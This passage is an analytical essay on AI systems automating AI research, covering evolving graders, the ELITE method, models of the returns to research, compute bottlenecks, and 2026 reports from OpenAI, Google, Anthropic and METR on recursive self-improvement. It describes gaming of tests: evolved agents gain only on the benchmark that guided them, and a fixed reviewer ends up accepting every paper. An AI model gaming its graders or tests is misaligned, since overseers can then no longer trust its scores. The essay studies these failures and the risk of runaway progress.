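Running a program is also a test that takes little effort, but it covers only some of the situations the program may meet. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) selected 113 faulty patches (proposed changes to software) that were nearly right. On average, these passed 91 per cent of the tests for their task. Many would have passed a slightly less thorough set of tests.

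AI can already do some research well where a score exists. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and trained a model for about half an hour. It then tried to raise the model's scores on public safety benchmarks without much loss of general ability.

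The agents' best methods significantly reduced the faults and did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The improvements carried over to a benchmark that the agents hadn't used and to larger models, so the agents had probably not just found loopholes. But Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because people had already worked out how to measure them.

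AI can also be good at choosing experiments if the experiments lead to a score. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a model gets a fixed research problem, designs a series of experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent writes the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with less than half the compute, but the margin of error is wide because there were only eight tasks.

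### Where people have to judge

No program can check whether a research proposal is good, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses the opinions of experienced AI safety researchers as the standard. A language model wrote the proposals. The researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement between researchers was only 53 per cent before the discussions, and 68 per cent afterwards for the judgements they felt strongly about. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differ by at least two points. Baig and colleagues estimate human agreement on these pairs at 77 per cent.

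The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs. Each model's result has a margin of error of about ten points, and nearly all the models scored close enough to 50 per cent that they may have been guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance here, so better general ability doesn't guarantee better judgement of this kind.

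If the researchers' preferences are correct, a judge who is right with probability p achieves a fraction 2p − 1 of a perfect judge's improvement over random choice. A judge who is right 77 per cent of the time achieves 54 per cent of that improvement, and one who is right 60 per cent of the time achieves only 20 per cent. Selection with the weaker judge would still work, but much more slowly.

The models may be somewhat better than these figures suggest. They judged the proposals without a discussion, and Fable 5 reached 69 per cent on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it.

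Political science shows a similar gap between carrying out research and choosing what to study. Hall and Myers (2026) report in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Other researchers use what scientists did as the standard. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared work published in 2026 with more than 90,000 proposals that six models wrote based on the literature available in 2025. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the researchers, but rarely proposed the same concrete plans. A test like this can be run only after people have done the research, and it gives no credit for good ideas that nobody pursued.

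*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) compares eight models' choices of what to study next with those of the papers' authors. The models matched the authors' choice between 45.0 and 67.5 per cent of the time. Trehan and Chopra sensibly don't treat the authors' choices as correct, since doing so would penalise a model with better judgement than the authors.

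### Graders that evolve with the agents

One proposed solution is to let the graders evolve too. The Red Queen Gödel Machine takes its name from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's hypothesis that each species must keep adapting because its competitors do. It evolves AI agents that write papers, proofs or code alongside AI graders that judge them:

1. The system keeps one grader fixed for a while and uses it to score the agents' work.
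2. Meanwhile it evolves rival graders and scores them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected.
3. If a rival does better on these examples than the current grader, it takes over.
4. The system erases the scores that depended on the old grader and continues.

Changing graders prevents one common failure. When Iacob and colleagues kept the same paper reviewer, it ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's test papers, so its decisions no longer distinguished good papers from better ones. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted an average of 38.8 per cent of papers from a new writer developed with evolving reviewers, compared with 21.8 per cent from a system with a fixed reviewer and about the same cost. All four preferred the new writer, but the strictest accepted 2 per cent of its papers and the most lenient 81 per cent. No human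 experts read the papers, so it isn't clear how good they are.

The results for proofs depend even more on who does the grading. A panel of three AI graders gave the best evolved prover an average of 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-designed system. One of the graders had evolved alongside the prover. Without that grader's scores, the evolved prover averages 4.03 and the hand-designed system 4.08.

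On a coding benchmark, the evolved coder solved 23 of 28 new tasks, and the coder from a system without evolving reviewers solved 21. Better reviewing can't explain much of this small difference. Every evolved reviewer except the last accepted more than 80 per cent of the faulty patches, and the last took over only after the search had produced its best coder. The benchmark's own software tests scored the coders throughout the search. Work on the reviewers may have helped indirectly, because most accepted changes were to code that the coder and the reviewer shared.

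The fixed examples also limit how far the graders can improve. If each new grader must get at least one more example right than the grader it replaces, there can be no more replacements than examples, so a hundred human decisions allow at most a hundred improvements. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that even good examples confine the graders to the standards those examples contain, and that further gains must come from additional objectives.

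The reviewer from the system with a fixed test had accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones, so the researchers tried one such objective. After each replacement, they rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI papers that the old reviewer had accepted. This produced a reviewer that was about equally strict with AI and human papers, though its agreement with human decisions fell from 84 to 80 per cent. The new pressure also came from outside the loop, because the researchers decided that these papers deserved rejection.

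### Improvement without running the tasks

ELITE, a method from Ren and colleagues, improves a coding agent without testing its modified versions on coding tasks. In each round, a language model reads the agent's code, looks for weaknesses and proposes seven changes. It makes each change in a separate copy, then writes a new version that combines the changes that work well together. In one case, it combined a change that let the agent read very long outputs with one that showed it when a command had failed.

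Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley Gödel Machines, which selected agents by their scores on SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench. They also tested the final agents on two benchmarks that played no part in the search:

| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
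| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE without validity checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

The two Gödel machines gained more than 25 points on the benchmark that guided them and almost nothing on the others, a clear example of selection improving only what the test measures. The samples had just 50 or 60 tasks each, but these figures are averages of three runs. In a single run, Ren and colleagues also changed ELITE to test the seven versions on SWE-bench Pro tasks and keep the best one. Its score on that benchmark rose to 91.7 per cent, but its Polyglot score was 62.0 per cent, slightly below the starting agent's.

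ELITE still relies on outside information. The researchers wrote fixed checks that reject any version that doesn't compile, can't load its tools or breaks the rules for calling them. Without these checks, the search ended with a worse agent than it started with. The search also uses the language model's knowledge of programming, much of which the model learned from code that people had written and tested. That knowledge helps the model spot a missing error message, but the knowledge doesn't grow during the search because the model's weights stay the same.

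In the one run that Ren and colleagues followed closely, the first new version raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0 to 81.7 per cent. Four more accepted versions added a net gain of only five points, and two of them lowered the score. ELITE kept those two because it did not run the tasks and so could not detect the drops.

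## Whether AI's contribution to AI research outpaces rising difficulty

The programs that evolve their own code leave the language model inside them unchanged, but AI companies increasingly use their current model to help build the next one. This larger loop involves a company's researchers, AI agents and data centres.

Selection plays a part in this loop, because researchers try many changes on small models and keep those that raise the scores. But most of the work is directed engineering. People and agents diagnose faults, write code and interpret experiments, and they usually have some reason to expect a change to help before they try it. Whether the loop runs away depends on whether each improvement in AI adds more to research than the growing difficulty takes away, not on how much of the loop counts as evolution.

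### Returns to research

The returns to research, r, are the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles once. Efficiency here means how much AI work a fixed set of chips can do, and cumulative effort is all the research done so far. If S is efficiency and Q is cumulative effort, both starting at 1, then

S = Q^r

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the effort added per unit of time is proportional to S. In suitable units of time,

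dQ/dt = S

and the two equations together give

dS/dt = rS^(2 − 1/r)

This is the growth equation with φ = 2 − 1/r, so growth runs away when r is above 1. The model of hominid brains gives the same formula, with p in place of r.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
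| 3 | 0.63 | 2.7 years |

If r were only slightly above 1, progress would accelerate gradually. Suppose software could become only about a thousand times more efficient before reaching its limits, which means its efficiency could double about ten times. With an r of 1.2, the tenth doubling would be less than three times as fast as the first, compared with 64 times as fast with an r of 3.

### Estimates of r

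To estimate r from history, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of cumulative research effort. Both are hard to measure. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. If research effort doubled every year over the same period, r would be 1.5, but the uncertainty about efficiency alone would put it anywhere from 0.9 to 2.4. If effort doubled every eight months, the central estimate of r would fall to 1.

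Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) of Forethought found that software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing, which means that r is probably above 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, models what would follow. The answer depends on r, on how much faster research becomes when AI first takes it over, and on how far software is from its limits. According to Davidson and Houlden, both papers draw heavily on a 2024 study by Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, and colleagues, so the two papers aren't independent evidence about r.

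Past research may also be a poor guide to a laboratory staffed by AI. When a company doubles its researchers, some duplicate one another's work, so useful effort less than doubles. An r calculated from the number of researchers already includes this loss, but applying it to AI means assuming that adding a million copies of one AI wastes no more effort than adding people did. The copies may tend to have the same ideas, though they may also coordinate better than people.

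The technology writer Ramez Naam is much less optimistic. In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even with fully autonomous AI researchers. In terms of Yudkowsky's chain reaction, each improvement would lead to only 0.1 to 0.2 further ones, so the whole chain would add 11 to 25 per cent to the original gain. Naam accepts that the data are poor and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. His estimate is so far from Forethought's that neither side can yet use r to settle the argument.

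### Software, chip design and chip production

If a laboratory's use of AI to improve AI software is not enough to produce runaway progress, hardware improvements might still contribute. Researchers at Forethought distinguish three feedback loops. In the first, AI improves AI software, as AlphaEvolve did on a small scale when it shortened Gemini's training. In the second, AI designs better chips, and in the third, AI and eventually robots build more chip factories.

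The loops reinforce one another because the number of AI researchers that can run depends on both software efficiency and computing power. Suppose each doubling of cumulative effort yields 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.4 doublings of computing power. Neither loop would run away alone, but the two together would, because their returns add up to 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1.

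The loops also run at very different speeds. A laboratory can use a better training method in its next model. A better chip design is useful only once a factory has made the chips, and a new factory takes years to build. If the software loop needs help from the other two, a runaway is still possible, but it would probably start slowly and be visible to outsiders.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

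The equations above assume that research grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers. But testing an idea for a training method usually requires training a model, which uses the same scarce chips.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Above 1, plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, the scarcer input holds everything back. If thinking and experiments start out equally important, and only thinking increases, research output rises as follows:

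| σ | Ten times as much thinking | A thousand times as much thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times the output | 266 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| Close to 0 | No increase | No increase |

Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first empirical estimate of σ for leading AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on research computing and wages. In their baseline model, computing power and labour are strong substitutes, so the software loop could accelerate without more chips. Their alternative model accounts for the growing computing power needed for experiments at the scale of the largest current models, and it puts σ close to 0. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments are good enough. Whitfill and Wu say that their data are limited and that they would like to run randomised trials.

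Eth and Davidson had already replied to this kind of objection. Better algorithms have reduced the computing power that experiments need as well as improving models, so the same chips can run more and more experiments. This reply works if researchers can learn what they need from small models, but not if a useful test needs as many chips as a full training run. In that case, a better algorithm produces a better model without freeing any chips for another test.

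There is a little evidence from people who face the choice. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), researchers said they would give up a median of 30 per cent of their team's computing power to keep their most advanced coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its headcount. If σ were close to 0 and chips were the scarce input, nobody should give up chips for the extra labour that agents provide. The answers also suggest that researchers value a given share of their chips more than the same share of their colleagues. But these trades were hypothetical, and three months is too short for a shortage of large experiments to have its full effect.

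*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists three possible shortages besides experiments: human labour, the computing power that runs the AI researchers, and the computing power that trains the finished model. Human labour matters as long as AI can do only part of the work. For example, if people still have to do a tenth of the tasks, research runs into the tenfold limit that Thorstad's bottleneck argument implies.

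*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates two effects of better AI. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more of the work AI can already do. Greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In the example, an efficiency gain doesn't change the tenfold limit, but halving the human share raises it to twentyfold. An estimate of r based only on efficiency leaves out the effect of greater capability. The model also doesn't cover shortages of computing power for experiments or training.

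### What OpenAI and Google reported

In 2026 the laboratories began publishing figures on how much of their research AI was doing. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked. The median researcher's agents used more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices in mid-August, and $2,400 by October.

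The agents also got better at the work. OpenAI estimates how long each task would take a person, then checks whether the agent completed it unaided:

| Time a person would need | Completed in March | Completed in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents completed 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) also reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned to delegate the tasks agents do well, the success rate would rise even if the agents didn't improve.

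Most of the ideas still came from people. The researchers who worked on the main stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher's idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

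These figures measure research inputs. To measure output, OpenAI uses its own version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests of AI models. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the best models had gained 16.4 points a year on it since August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate was 14 points a year since late 2024. The first pace is about 17 per cent faster, but even this difference may not be real, because the two estimates cover different periods and use different versions of the index. Meanwhile, each researcher's agents were doing 11 times as much work in October as in May.

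Google said in April that AI generated 75 per cent of its new code. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has since said that this figure no longer means much, because AI influences every part of the code Google works on. But he also said the company was "pretty far from the end state of RSI" (recursive self-improvement), according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. He described AI agents working alongside researchers on various parts of model development.

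On November 29, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. According to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026), this meant AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks.

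The two statements can both be true, because AI can contribute a great deal to research long before it can do all of it. Neither statement shows that Google's progress has sped up. If research gets harder every year, a laboratory needs more effort just to keep its pace, and AI could be a major factor by supplying much of that effort. Frequent releases don't prove a speed-up either, because a company can release smaller improvements more often.

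### Why more AI work need not mean faster progress

One reason, according to OpenAI's September report, is that as agents take over the work that is easiest to automate, the remaining tasks take up more of the researchers' time and slow the rest of the work. Very little of its agents' output went to high-level planning, for example. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once.

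Agents also do work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Anthropic's Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they don't amount to four years of progress, because no company would have assigned an engineer to them for that long.

A third reason follows from the definition of r. Suppose research effort doubles every year, and AI suddenly doubles it once more. Software at first improves twice as fast as before, but only 1.33 times as fast after one year and 1.14 times after two, because the extra work has used up the easier discoveries sooner. This happens whatever the value of r. AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold the pace at double its old level, and has to grow faster still to make the pace rise further.

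### The doubling at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI research has sped up comes from Anthropic, though the figures in *When AI builds itself* mostly measure activity. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

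The most impressive of these figures comes from a test of how much Claude can speed up the training code of a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. But the goal and the score were fixed in advance, and selection with a reliable test works best on this sort of task.

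Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March, and the median respondent said they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a randomised trial described in *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They believed that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent, but it had added 19 per cent. The tools dated from early 2025 and were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown is out of date, but the misjudgement is still a reason to be careful with polls.

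METR, which ran that trial, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised it. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI but was very uncertain about that figure.

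If METR is right, AI's contribution outpaced the rising difficulty at one leading laboratory for about a year, which is a stronger result than a rising share of the work. Outsiders hadn't noticed partly because the estimate includes unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there had been one jump and otherwise no change of pace.

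The figure is uncertain, partly because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest, and partly because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. AI can also do much better on tests than at work. Anthropic cites a METR benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.6 could handle software tasks that take people 12 hours, whereas OpenAI's agents in October failed at more than half of real research tasks that take two to four hours. These results come from different models and measures, but Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmark forecasts and actual use is growing.

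The public also can't check most of the argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that explaining what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That is a reasonable motive, but with the evidence removed, readers have to rely largely on METR's judgement for the 80 per cent figure.

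A large productivity gain for individuals can become a much smaller one for the company. In October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If they were right about the tasks that AI speeds up, and those tasks make up 55 per cent of the work of building a model, overall progress would be twice as fast, which matches METR's finding. Making AI infinitely fast at the same tasks would raise this only to 2.2 times. On these assumptions, nearly all further acceleration has to come from AI taking on new kinds of work, such as choosing what to study.

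Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic had set a threshold for stricter security and monitoring at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic said its models had not reached this point. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the models of mid-July already had.

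Crossing that threshold is different from entering a runaway, in which the pace would have to keep rising. METR's estimate compares the average pace before October 2025 with the average since, so it measures a single change of speed. Other causes probably did much to start that change in late 2025, and AI's share of the credit grew afterwards. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. We can't tell from a single change of speed whether the pace will double again in the next year or stay the same.
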